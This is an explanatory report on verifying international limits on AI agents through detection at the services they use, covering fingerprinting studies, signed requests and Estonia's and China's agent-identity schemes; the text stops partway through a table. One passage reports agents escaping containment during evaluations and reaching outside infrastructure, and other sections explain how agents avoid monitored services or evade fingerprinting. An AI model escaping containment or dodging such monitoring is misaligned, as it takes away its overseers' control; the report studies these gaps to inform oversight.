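# Can detecting AI agents where they act verify restrictions on them, when some services and countries do not take part?

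## What would it mean to verify a restriction on AI agents by watching where they act?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through software, with little human direction. For example, an agent asked to book a flight opens the airline's website, compares fares, fills in the form and pays, whereas a chatbot answers the person typing to it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between agents, which interact directly with the world, and chatbots, which interact only with their users. An agent's principal is the person or organisation, if any, on whose behalf it acts. Agents are not legal persons, so a fine or a court order must be imposed on a principal, a developer or some other human or company.

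When several governments agree to limit AI agents, each will want evidence that the others are complying. Verification means gathering that evidence, and is separate from enforcement, which is the response to a breach. Research on verifying AI agreements has looked for evidence mainly in chips, in data centres and among the people who work with them. The traces that agents leave at the point of action could also provide evidence. The point of action is the service an agent uses to affect the world, such as a website, bank, host or exchange, rather than the place where its model is trained or run.

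Only some of these services would help a verifier. A participating service tries to recognise agents and shares what it finds with the verifier. A touchpoint is any contact between an agent and a service or person that could in principle notice it, including a shop that reports to no one or a customer who finds an email slightly odd. Coverage is the share of agents' actions that take place on participating services. If agents take a thousand actions in a day and seven hundred take place on participating services, coverage is 70%. In practice nobody knows the total, because no one counts the actions that take place elsewhere.

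### What would count as a breach

A restriction could be a ban on some agents, a licensing requirement or a temporary halt, and a service would have to detect something different in each case.

A ban might cover agents that copy themselves to new servers, or agents that control money with no human principal. Running even one such agent would breach the ban. A service sees only an action, and from that it has to establish that software took the action and that the software is of the forbidden kind. A single contact often doesn't show what kind of software it is. For example, a bank that handles a transfer can't see whether the payer has copied itself anywhere.

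Under a licence, a regulator approves certain agents on certain terms. An agent breaches the restriction if it acts without a valid licence or outside its terms. Licensed agents have good reason to show their licences, so the service has to sort the remaining traffic into humans and unlicensed agents. Chan and colleagues compare linking agents to legal identities with number plates, which tie cars to drivers through a registry. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because a car without a plate is still obviously a car, while an unlicensed agent filling in a web form may look like a person. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of verifying large-scale computing into checking that declared uses comply and checking that there are no undeclared ones. Verifying a licence likewise involves checking that licensed agents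 keep to their terms and, which is harder, that no unlicensed agents are acting.

A temporary halt bars a class of agents from acting between two dates, so any action by one of them in that period is a breach. A halt on every agent is the easiest of the restrictions to check, because services don't have to tell permitted agents from prohibited ones. The one real case resembling a halt involved a single company. In June 2026, a US government directive required the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days. Any customer could have tested that halt by sending a request, but customers had no way to test whether staff inside the company went on using the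 models.

### Whether any such agreement exists

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement restricts autonomous agents in any of these ways. The closest legal instrument is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not to restrict agents. It had not entered into force by the autumn. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio explains in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). In late October, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Twenty-nine countries signed another AI treaty in July, but it establishes an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai,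 as Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

The rest are calls and proposals. In September, 22 leaders signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks UN member states to explore creating an institution that could enable verification. Days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thinks it is too late to ask for a safety pause and would rather build institutions that set safeguards and standards. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has asked for a multilateral framework "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He made the request at a summit in Barbados that did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, according to *Omenirea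 trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, from the Romanian agency Mediafax. Britain wants the G20 to agree a compact in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what form it would take, and it would need American and Chinese consent, according to the Greek outlet Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which draws on reporting by Politico.

That consent looks distant. Neither the United States nor China signed the September call, and President Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments do have an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions. But according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, it appears in no written statement from their talks, and neither side has explained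 how anyone would monitor compliance. On the signatures so far, the countries outside an agreement would include the two that are home to most frontier AI developers.

### Why look at the point of action at all

Verification through chips and data centres works best when the violation is large. Baker and colleagues confine their study to activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller users. Training a frontier model falls within that scope, but an individual agent may need only a small fraction of that computing power and can run far from any large data centre.

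A single agent can also run as many copies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it important for many policy goals to monitor every copy of a deployed model, but difficult because the monitor must know everywhere the model runs. The most promising solution they identify is to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, inside a closely watched data centre. This could work for a model whose developer keeps the weights secure, but not once the weights have got out, because nobody can recall them.

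Even a complete inventory of models would leave a gap in verification, because the model is often the wrong thing to count. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for a model set up for a particular user, with its own history and tools. Two instances of one model can do different things. A licensed AI travel agent and an unlicensed AI debt collector might run on the same model and servers, so an inspector who had counted every chip in the building might still not know which of them had a licence.

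All these instances must interact with something outside themselves to have an effect. Chan and colleagues treat this as a "leverage point" because limiting an agent's interactions limits the harm it can do. Some of the services that agents interact with already check who their customers are, for reasons unrelated to AI. Banks must do so by law, and many sites require a login, though a login often identifies only a pseudonym.

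The exception is that an agent can affect the world through its principal. If it draws up a plan on a private machine and its owner carries the plan out by hand, the agent never interacts with an outside service. Evidence from the point of action therefore suits rules about what agents do on other people's systems. Someone could break a rule about what anyone may run in private for months without producing any such evidence.

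### Who would break the rule

The likely rule-breakers differ in which services they meet and in why they might stay away from the watched ones.

**A state** is the adversary Scher and Thiergart have in mind. It is sophisticated, well resourced and trying to conceal the violation. It can run agents on its own servers, and those agents may deal largely with targets, such as a foreign ministry's mail system, so most of the touchpoints would belong to the people it acts against. It avoids detection because exposure could bring down the agreement or give rivals an excuse to leave. Unlike the others, a state that has joined is also exposed if it refuses to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could then presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A verifier cannot presume this when a country that never joined refuses to cooperate.

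**A company** wants revenue, so it needs customers, advertising, contracts and a way to get paid. Several of these involve businesses that check whom they deal with. A licence costs money, takes time to get and may come with terms the company dislikes, so the company has reason to avoid services that ask for one. But it may lose customers with each service it gives up, and a company with staff or assets in a member state has more to lose than one without.

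**An individual** may leave very little to see, perhaps only a rented server or a home computer, a few consumer accounts, and a model that someone else built. Some may avoid the licence to commit fraud or protect their privacy, while others may not be avoiding it at all because they have never heard of it. A verifier's list of detected agents could easily fill up with agents run by people who didn't know about the licence, and would then be a poor guide to those who took care to avoid detection.

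**An agent outside its developer's control** is doing something that nobody it works for wants. Biometric Update describes cases from 2026. During an evaluation in July, OpenAI agents escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Systems that Anthropic was testing reached third parties' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. None of these systems had customers yet. Such an agent encounters whichever services lie between it and its task. It has no licence fee to save or reputation to protect, so it would have reason to avoid a monitored service only if detection interfered with the task.

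### A small firm outside the agreement

Suppose a group of states agrees to ban unlicensed autonomous agents. Each member promises to keep such agents from serving customers or using services on its territory, wherever they run. A joint agency, the verifier, collects reports from participating services.

In a country outside the group, a four-person firm runs an agent that translates and lays out product manuals. The agent finds small manufacturers online, writes to them, quotes a price, does the work and collects the money. It uses a model that anyone can download, on a server rented in the firm's country. The firm has not applied for a licence.

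None of this is illegal in the firm's own country, and foreign inspectors have no right to see the server. The breach begins when the agent sells a manual to a manufacturer in a member state, or uses a service there to make the sale. A report of that sale would be evidence about both the firm and the member state, which promised to keep unlicensed agents out. Strictly speaking, only the finding about the member state is verification, because neither the firm nor its government agreed to the rule.

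A single order involves several companies, and each sees only part of what happens. The manufacturer's purchasing clerk sees a supplier who replies promptly and politely. The payment company sees a merchant account in the name of one of the four owners. The hosting company can see that software is running, but that country doesn't require it to report this to anyone. The verifier can therefore learn nothing even if all three companies are honest and attentive.

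### The rule-breaker chooses where to act

The main objection to this approach is that a verifier who watches some services learns only about the agents that use them, and the people with the most to hide have the most reason to go elsewhere. Suppose coverage is 95%, meaning that 95 of every hundred actions agents take are on participating services. Licensed agents may have taken all 95, and the other five may all belong to a firm that is breaking the restriction. The verifier could then see nearly everything agents do and still miss every breach.

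A clean record is equally consistent with there being no unlicensed agents and with all of them having moved to services that report nothing. Recruiting more services could even make the record harder to interpret. If the firm leaves each service as it joins, detections fall while sales continue, and the verifier may mistake the fall for compliance. Chan and colleagues concede that their own proposals have a related limitation, since IDs for agents are useful only if other parties can recognise them, and some of the infrastructure they describe depends heavily on wide adoption. An ID scheme with few adopters would be of little use, but detection across many services could mislead the verifier if some services don't take part.

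A rule-breaker cannot always avoid participating services, though. If the manufacturers the firm sells to in member states will pay only through participating companies, the firm must deal with those companies or lose the sale. An agent whose task is to get into a particular ministry's systems has to interact with them. An individual who has never heard of the verifier cannot deliberately avoid it. The strength of the remaining objection depends on which services a given rule-breaker can do without, and on whether the services it does use can recognise an agent that has not identified itself.

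## How does a participating service tell that an agent is acting?

A service can learn that a visitor is an agent from the agent's operator, or infer it from features of the visit. If the operator identifies the agent, the service is unlikely to mistake a person for one, but this requires the operator's cooperation. In 2026 several research teams tested whether websites can detect agents without that cooperation.

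### Names that agents give themselves

A program that requests a web page normally sends a user-agent string, a short text that describes what kind of software it is. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) notes that well-behaved AI crawlers, including OpenAI's, often name themselves in this string, so a website can block them with a simple rule. Crawlers only collect pages, whereas agents that fill in forms and click buttons usually work through a real browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) notes that many of these agents therefore send the same generic string as a human using that browser. A program can also give a false name, because nothing in the string proves who sent it.

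Wang and colleagues tested how well one widely used defence copes with this. They built a website and protected it with the free AI-bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that handles and filters traffic for other websites. They sent seven agents to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. The controls fully blocked only Meta's Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the researchers suspect that Cloudflare recognised it because it identified itself. Cloudflare also refused some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but those companies' agents ran on the researchers' own computers and continued working. The team did not test Cloudflare's paid products, which may do better.

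If the researchers are right about Manus, it lost access because it identified itself, while agents that did not identify themselves kept their access. If services use declarations mainly to block agents, operators will have a reason to stop declaring them.

### Signed requests

A cryptographic signature lets a service check that a request comes from the operator it names, which is called agent authentication. One method, Web Bot Auth, is in draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the protocol. The operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other in a directory at a standard address on its website. When the agent requests a page, its software signs part of the request with the secret key and adds a line giving the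 directory's location. The service fetches the public key and checks the signature against it. A match shows that the request comes from someone who holds the secret key, because nobody else could have produced the signature.

The service then needs a list to decide whether to deal with that operator. As Xu and Li explain in *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), Cloudflare's Signed agents programme recognises agents by checking their signatures against public keys that operators have registered. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card with their identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The registry in its title lists the fields a card can contain, not approved agents. Operators can also write whatever purpose they choose on the card. To check whether an agent is licensed, a verifier would need a separate list of licensed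 agents, such as a national register.

The method is new. Meunier (2025) announced early drafts on a standards mailing list in May 2025, and the version by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, was still a working-group draft at the start of September 2026.

### What a missing signature shows

A valid signature shows that a request comes from a cooperating operator, but a service can infer almost nothing from a missing one, because people browsing the web don't sign their requests either. Signing is also voluntary, and Wang and colleagues point out that an operator that takes part can choose which requests to sign.

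Suppose a website receives 1,000 visits: 900 from people, 60 from agents that sign their requests, 30 from lawful agents that don't, and 10 from prohibited agents, which also don't sign. A missing signature barely helps the site identify prohibited agents, because they make up 1% of all visits and about 1.1% of the 940 unsigned ones.

If a licence required every licensed agent to sign, a missing signature would be evidence of a breach whenever the service could establish by some other means that the visitor was an agent. Without those other means, the service still could not tell the 10 prohibited agents from the 900 people.

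Adoption of Web Bot Auth looks patchy among the agents researchers have examined. Wang and colleagues say that four of their seven agents do not take part: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents and mention signature headers for only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Both teams chose prominent products, which may not resemble the agents that individuals and small firms build. Neither team counted the websites that check signatures.

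The figures for websites don't directly measure how many check signatures. Fayolle and colleagues cite the survey company W3Techs, which found Cloudflare on 22.7% of websites in May 2026, but a site can use Cloudflare without checking signatures. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found active bot-blocking on only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites. Cloudflare reported that AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025, a figure that Wang and colleagues repeat. Cloudflare sells controls on such bots, so it has an interest in the number. The number also combines agents with crawlers and doesn't show how much of the traffic was signed.

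### Recognising agents that do not declare themselves

Fingerprinting means recognising software from technical and behavioural traits that it does not declare. A service can note where a connection comes from and how the visitor's software sets up encryption, a step called the TLS handshake. Once the page loads, a script can read browser details, such as screen size and fonts, and record typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Researchers use labelled visits to train a classifier, a program that learns which combinations of traits go with which agent.

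Fayolle and colleagues collected 1,383 visits by people, older automation tools and six agents to sites the researchers had built. Their classifier labelled each visit as coming from a specific agent or tool, or from a person. It was right 60% of the time using only the internet address and network, 45% using only the TLS handshake, and 93% using browser details. Using all of these together, it was right 99.3% of the time.

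Agents running on a company's servers were the easiest to recognise, because those servers tend to be set up alike. The classifier identified ChatGPT Agent from its handshake every time. Agents running on a user's own computer were harder to recognise, because they share the user's internet connection and may also share the browser. Some products offer a "stealth" setting, which in these tests often made the agent easier to recognise. The human visits all came from two of the researchers' computers, so the experiment did not test the classifier on the variety of machines people use.

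Wang and colleagues dealt with part of that problem by asking 56 students to use their own computers. Each of the seven agents made 1,000 runs through the flight, shopping and forum tasks. The team scored its classifier, FP-Agent, by F1, which combines the share of its identifications that were right with the share of visits of each kind that it found, and has a maximum of 1. Browser details alone gave 0.82, largely because three agents had identical details when they ran on the same kind of computer. Behaviour alone, meaning typing, scrolling and mouse movements, gave almost 1. For example, the students moved the pointer along a path towards each button, while the agents' pointers jumped to it. Combining browser details with behaviour produced no errors. FP-Agent needed about one minute of activity to approach its best result with both sets of traits, and about three with behaviour alone.

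Kang and colleagues also got their best results from behaviour. They recorded 30 visits by each of six agents and three conventional crawlers, and one visit by each of 30 people. From behaviour alone, their classifier identified every agent and recognised every person. The TLS handshake and related connection settings gave an F1 of only 0.74, and the technical headers sent with each request gave 0.79. Neither ever identified Google's Gemini agent, because its network traces were almost identical to those of the Claude and ChatGPT agents. But a service sees little behaviour early in a visit, and after three requests the classifier's score from behaviour was only a little over 0.6.

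All 30 people in that study used one of the researchers' laptops, which could have made them artificially easy to recognise. The combined score stayed perfect after the team removed traits that might reveal the computer or its network. This is only partly reassuring, because behaviour alone already gave a perfect score.

A service that enforces a ban on agents must also distinguish them from ordinary scripts, which follow fixed rules and which the ban may not cover. Xu and Li recorded twelve people, three kinds of agent and several kinds of script on a test shopping site. Scripts and agents that used the same tools had identical network fingerprints, so the researchers used what happened on the page to tell them apart. They tested four classifiers on shopping tasks that were absent from the training data, and the classifiers labelled 95.8% of visits correctly on average. Every error was a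 script labelled as an agent or an agent labelled as a script. One classifier made no mistakes, but two others labelled about 13% of script visits as agents, so a verifier relying on either would have counted lawful scripts as breaches.

### How often people would be flagged

In the last three studies, the classifier never labeled a person as an agent when it had all the traits, but the samples of people were small. If a test finds no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

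| Study | Human sessions tested | Mistaken for agents | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | about 109 | 0 | about 3% |
| Kang and colleagues | 30 | 0 | about 10% |
| Xu and Li | 24 | 0 | about 12% |

Even these ceilings are probably too low, because some sessions came from the same person; Xu and Li's 24 sessions, for example, came from four people. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that students are a narrow group. Someone who navigates a page using only the keyboard leaves no pointer movements either, and might look more like an agent than the students did. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would affect many people on a busy site.

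The results also depend on the web page running a script in the visitor's browser. Xu and Li note that when software connects directly to an interface built for programs, the service can observe only the requests. Payment companies such as Stripe and PayPal already offer agents connections that need no browser. Over these connections, a service can't observe the typing and pointer movements that worked so well in the experiments. It can't observe them over email either, which the translation firm's agent relies on.

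### Agents the classifier has not met

All these classifiers were limited to identifying agents in their training data, but a prohibited agent may be one that nobody has recorded. Wang and colleagues did not design FP-Agent to identify unfamiliar agents, although they think some differences between agents and people may carry over to new ones. Kang and colleagues did not test new versions or configurations, and warn that their classifier may perform worse as agents change. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably during four months of work.

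When Wang and colleagues trained FP-Agent on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser details brought the score back to between 0.93 and 0.97. A verifier would therefore want training data from many kinds of website, including ones unlike shops or forums.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, did test unfamiliar systems, but on a different question. They assumed that the service already knew its visitor was an agent, and tried to identify which language model the agent used. When all 14 models used the same harness, the software through which a model views and operates a browser, the F1 score for the most recognisable model reached 0.96. The average across all models was 0.27 after ten recorded actions and 0.75 over complete visits. A classifier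 trained on one harness did little better than guessing on another, and scored between 0.74 and 0.81 only after training on both.

The team then left each model out of the training data in turn and tested whether the classifier could distinguish its visits from those of the models used in training. On the measure they used, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier scored above 0.60 for most of the omitted models, and its best score was 0.84. For ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, which had been the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, the classifier scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. An agent that is easy to recognise once a service has examples of it may therefore be very hard to notice before then.

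None of the studies that included people reports testing whether the classifier could tell an agent from a person when that agent was left out of the training data. A verifier would need that result most. The translation firm built its own agent, so no service would have a labelled example of it to train a classifier on.

### Testing whether a language model is taking part

Xu and Li also tried an active test, which works like a CAPTCHA but looks for evidence of a language model instead of a human. The service generates a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, full of names and measurements, and asks a question about it. In one example, the report describes laboratory results for six substances, and the visitor has to say which of two receptors had the higher value on a particular measure. The service has the answer because it chose the values, and it can create the test and check the reply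 in about a third of a millisecond.

Eight language models answered 96.5% of the same 100 questions correctly overall, and individual models scored from 85% to 100%. Two simple scripts scored 21% and 4%, so some of the questions were too easy. The models typically took 1.4 to 6.1 seconds and used an average of 1,647 tokens, the fragments of text developers use to measure and charge for a model's work.

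The test suits a service that wants to admit agents and keep out scripts, which is the use Xu and Li intend. It also addresses a weakness of signed requests, since a fixed script can use an authenticated agent identity without involving a model. The test is less useful for enforcing a restriction, because a person could read the report and answer the question, and an agent presenting itself as a person would have no reason to take a test meant for agents. As with signatures, the service learns mainly about agents whose operators want it to recognise them.

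### What a detection leaves open

Once a service has correctly detected an agent, it still has to find out whether the agent is prohibited. A fingerprint points to a product such as Browser Use, which anyone can download. If a licensed company and an unlicensed one run the same version in the same way, their visits may look identical. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would treat two agents as one system if they had the same technical setup and way of making decisions. Knowing which model an agent uses doesn't show whether it is prohibited either, and the way it scrolls down a page doesn't show whether it copies itself or controls money without a human principal.

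A signature is more useful here, because the service can look up the signer on a list of licensed operators. But the signer may be a company that runs agents for many customers. A signature from ChatGPT Agent identifies OpenAI, not the principal, who is the customer who gave the instruction. OpenAI may know who that customer is, but the website doesn't learn it from the signature.

Sometimes the website has a name from another source, such as a customer account or a payment card, but the person who opened the account may not be the agent's principal. A verifier can trace a detected agent to an accountable person only if someone has already recorded the connection. Whether anyone must record it depends on the law where the agent's operator is based or where the service does business.

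## Which rules give agents an identity, and where do they stop?

An agent identity regime is a set of rules that tie an agent to a registered identifier and an accountable principal. Estonia and China set out plans for national regimes in 2026, and both plans leave registration voluntary.

### What an agent ID contains

Chan and colleagues define an agent ID as, at a minimum, a unique identifier for one agent instance. It needs cryptographic protection so that other agents can't copy it. An ID can also include a description of the system, a link to the person or company behind it, and certificates, which are claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval. The name of the person or company need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when there is a legal reason to, much as internet providers share customer details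 in criminal investigations.

IDs would help most after something has gone wrong. If one agent defrauds customers on five shopping sites, the sites could tell from its ID that they all dealt with the same agent. Login tokens can't show this, because each works with only one service. If an agent splits a harmful task among sub-agents it creates, an ID could link them to the original. A site could also block one agent without blocking everything else from the same company.

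Certificates could help a verifier tell whether an agent is prohibited, which a name alone doesn't show. But Chan and colleagues warn that some properties may be impossible to verify, and that certifiers may be incompetent or may not check at all. Their example is TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. Dishonest operators may be the most eager to get a certificate if it is easy to obtain.

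A prohibited agent could also use a stolen ID to pass as a licensed one, and investigators would then start with the wrong principal. Leaked records of an agent's activity could show attackers which users are worth targeting and which websites to plant malicious instructions on. Even operators who follow the rules might therefore hesitate to register.

### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan to give AI agents official digital identities. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the plan was meant to keep people from having to give an assistant access to all their rights, services and data. A person could instead limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or spending up to a set amount.

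Some people already delegate in the riskier way. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes an e-resident, a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity, who uses Anthropic's Claude to deal with the tax authority and manage bank accounts, and only occasionally enters a security code himself. If the agent works through his login, those services may have no record that an agent was involved.

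Officials narrowed the plan as they turned it into a bill. In June it covered agents acting for people, companies and organisations. Before the bill reached the cabinet, the government had limited registration to private individuals, with one agent each, and intended to see how that worked before going further. Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, said that agents would not receive their own identities. A person would register an extra code for themselves to show when a machine was acting for them, and a central database would record which agent acts for whom. The person would remain responsible for what the agent does, according to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes and responsibility will stay with humans*.

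Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the cabinet approved the bill, which amends the Public Information Act, on 12 November. Parliament also has to pass it before it becomes law. Supporters call the plan a bold step and critics call it a publicity stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

No ministry endorsed the bill by the deadline, and the Competition Authority and the Data Protection Inspectorate both found fault with it. Cybernetica, which helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments and called the bill dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR News that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also has a strong way to prove its identity or sign documents. He added that if that method were weaker than the national ID card and someone gave the agent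 all their powers, overall security would fall. Estonia's IT industry association wanted clearer rules on responsibility, for example when a business owner asks an agent to send data to the statistics office.

Vahtras replied that legislation often holds up innovation, so the government wanted the law ready before the technology. If engineers conclude that secure signing for agents is too complicated or expensive, the government would lose little by abandoning the plan. She also stressed that the bill does not require any person or service to do anything.

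Her argument is reasonable for an experiment in public services. But for verification, Ansper's objection is decisive, because without a way to prove that a code belongs to the agent using it, any program could quote it.

### China's agent-identity layer

In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), He, Shan and colleagues describe China's more elaborate system, a national service that links agents to verified people or organisations without telling websites who they are. The researchers work for organisations that built the system or run parts of it. They wrote before its public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so their evidence comes from the design and internal testing.

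To register an agent, a person first proves their identity, including through a facial check, to a service that China's Ministry of Public Security runs. The ministry sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under the country's economic planning agency. The person then installs the Center's software where their agents run, and each agent has its own pair of keys, like those used for signed requests. The Center records which agent belongs to which reference number and issues a credential. Organisations follow a similar process but are checked against China's register of organisations.

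When a service asks for proof, the agent uses the credential to show that it has a verified principal, without revealing who that is. The service keeps a record of the contact. To get the name, a legal authority must order the Center to hand over the reference number and then order the ministry to match it to a person, because neither body can identify the principal alone.

He and colleagues call this "split-knowledge binding". They want to protect people and small firms from having to identify themselves to every platform their agents use. They acknowledge that the protection fails against a state that can compel both bodies, as China's can. No technical control blocks an improper request, and nobody tells the person traced that it has happened.

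The system would give investigators more to work with than Estonia's code, since services keep records that lead, in two steps, to a person. It has several weaknesses as evidence about a restriction on agents:

- The person may be a front. An organiser can pay or coerce someone to pass the identity check, and a trace will then correctly identify the wrong person. Because the ministry checks each person only once, that person can go on to register any number of agents. He and colleagues expect a black market, as happened with earlier real-name systems.
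- Sub-agents that share their parent's connection to the system also share its keys, so their signatures are identical. If an agent under a ban on self-copying made fifty such copies, a service might have records of only one agent.
- The service keeps proof only of interactions in which the agent presents its credential or signs. If the agent causes harm in some other way, investigators need ordinary evidence.

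He and colleagues also write that the software connecting agents to the system prevents any of them from bypassing the identity layer. This can be true only of agents whose owners install that software, and only at services that ask for the credential. He and colleagues say that a person knowingly accepts accountability for an agent by registering it, and that someone who never registers an agent is not responsible for it. A court might disagree, but the register would contain nothing to connect that person to the agent.

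### What happens to an agent that never registers

| | Estonia's agent code | China's agent-identity layer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must register? | Nobody. Private individuals may register one agent each. | Nobody. People and organisations may register their agents. |
| Who must check? | Nobody. | Each service decides whether to ask for a credential. |
| What happens to an unregistered agent? | Nothing. | It may operate, but a service that requires a credential can refuse it. |
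| Does it cover a foreign company's agent? | No. No company can register one at first. | Apparently not, unless the company appears in China's register of organisations. |

Both designs make sense for delegating authority. Someone who wants a tax office or bank to accept an agent has a reason to register it, and the service has a reason to want proof that the agent is acting within its powers. Someone running a prohibited agent has no reason to register it, and neither regime provides a way to look for unregistered agents.

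In Estonia, a service that knew it was dealing with an agent without a code would still have no evidence of wrongdoing, because the first version of the scheme would not give codes to companies' agents or to a person's second agent. China's registration system also doesn't prohibit operating an unregistered agent. According to He and colleagues, the pressure to register is likely to grow as more services ask for credentials, but they don't know whether a future law will make registration compulsory.

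If the translation firm's agent from the earlier example sells a manual to an Estonian manufacturer, the firm has no duty to register, and it couldn't register the agent as a company. The manufacturer has no duty to ask for a code. The sale would breach the imagined ban on unlicensed agents but would be consistent with Estonia's actual bill.

American work on agent identity doesn't impose these duties either. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work on standards, which private companies adopt voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. A 2026 International Monetary Fund note addresses a narrower question, how to know which agent is behind a payment. Such notes are advisory and cannot oblige governments or banks to register or check anything.

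An identity regime could provide evidence about a restriction only if a government made registration compulsory and required services to check for it. Checking would be difficult because a service can demand an ID from every visitor only if all its visitors are agents. Chan and colleagues note that services which also deal with ordinary software would struggle, since ordinary programs have no IDs. Services that deal with people would have the same problem, because a missing ID, like a missing signature, doesn't distinguish an agent from a person.

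Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents as a partial answer. A service could give agents their own connection, require an ID there, and allow more requests on it than on the ordinary website. An agent that compares thousands of hotel prices would gain a lot from the faster channel, but the translation firm's agent, which might send a few dozen emails a day, would gain almost nothing. Separate channels may therefore attract high-volume commercial agents and leave out slower ones, including any that are dangerous. Chan and colleagues also think the opportunity may not last, because agents have had trouble with websites designed for people but could soon use them well.

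### Agents with foreign identities

An agent identity registered in one country may not be recognised in another. He and colleagues compare a Chinese agent identity to a Chinese national ID card, which is not valid as a travel document. Services in different countries would need either agreements between governments to recognise each other's agent identities or a mechanism independent of any one country, they write, but neither exists.

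Recognition would be difficult partly because the identities don't guarantee the same things. The European Union's digital identity wallet, which He and colleagues use as a contrast, lets the holder decide what to disclose in each transaction, including nothing. China's system hides the name from every business but lets the state recover it. A European service that accepted a Chinese credential would know that someone had verified the principal, but could not find out who the principal was. A Chinese service that accepted a European credential would receive a name only if the holder chose to share it.

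Tracing an agent to its principal is the larger problem. Suppose an agent registered in China defrauds a manufacturer in a country that belongs to the agreement. The manufacturer may have a record of the agent's credential, but only a Chinese legal process can link that to a name. The manufacturer also could not have the principal removed from the system, because removal requires a formal request from an authorised government agency. Without China's help, the verifier would have good evidence of the breach but would not know who was responsible.

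In the other direction, a government with weak courts might ask a member state to name the person behind an agent, claiming that the agent committed fraud when it actually distributes news for an exiled opposition group. He et al. argue that a state with strong legal protections must refuse such requests unless they meet its own standards of due process. They predict that the agent economy will therefore split between states that have those protections and states that don't. They deduce this from their framework, and no record of actual requests exists to test it. They say that the pattern of future recognition agreements could prove them wrong.

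If they are right, states with weak protections may decline to identify their agents' principals to a verifier because they gain nothing from helping, and states with strong protections may decline because they don't trust how the name would be used. An agreement could reduce this problem by asking for less information. China's design shows that a credential can prove one fact without revealing a name, so a service abroad might need to confirm only that an agent holds a valid licence. The country that issued the licence would then investigate any complaint itself.

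That arrangement depends on the issuing country being honest, but sometimes that country is the one under suspicion. A government that wanted to run prohibited agents could register them to cooperative citizens or shell companies and give them genuine credentials, as governments have given spies real passports in false names. Every participating service would find the credentials valid, and a verifier trying to learn who was behind an agent would have to rely on that government's answer.

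The translation firm is a simpler case, because its country may have no register to recognise or misuse. An identity requirement would affect the firm only if it needed a service that refuses anyone it cannot identify.

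## Which services must an agent use, and which of them can it find outside the regime?

The translation firm's agent needs six things to fill an order: a language model, a machine to run on, a network connection, accounts such as an email address, customers, and a way to collect money. Someone supplies each of these and could in principle notice the agent. This helps a verifier more if the supplier has a legal duty to look for agents and the firm can't switch to one that reports to nobody.

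The usual legal duty is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a service identifies the person or company opening an account before serving them. The check doesn't show whether a person or a program then uses the account. Few if any of these suppliers have a duty to look for agents, so the table shows only whether they must identify their customers.

| What the agent needs | Who could notice it | Must they identify the customer? | Is there a substitute outside the regime? | Can this firm avoid the touchpoint? |
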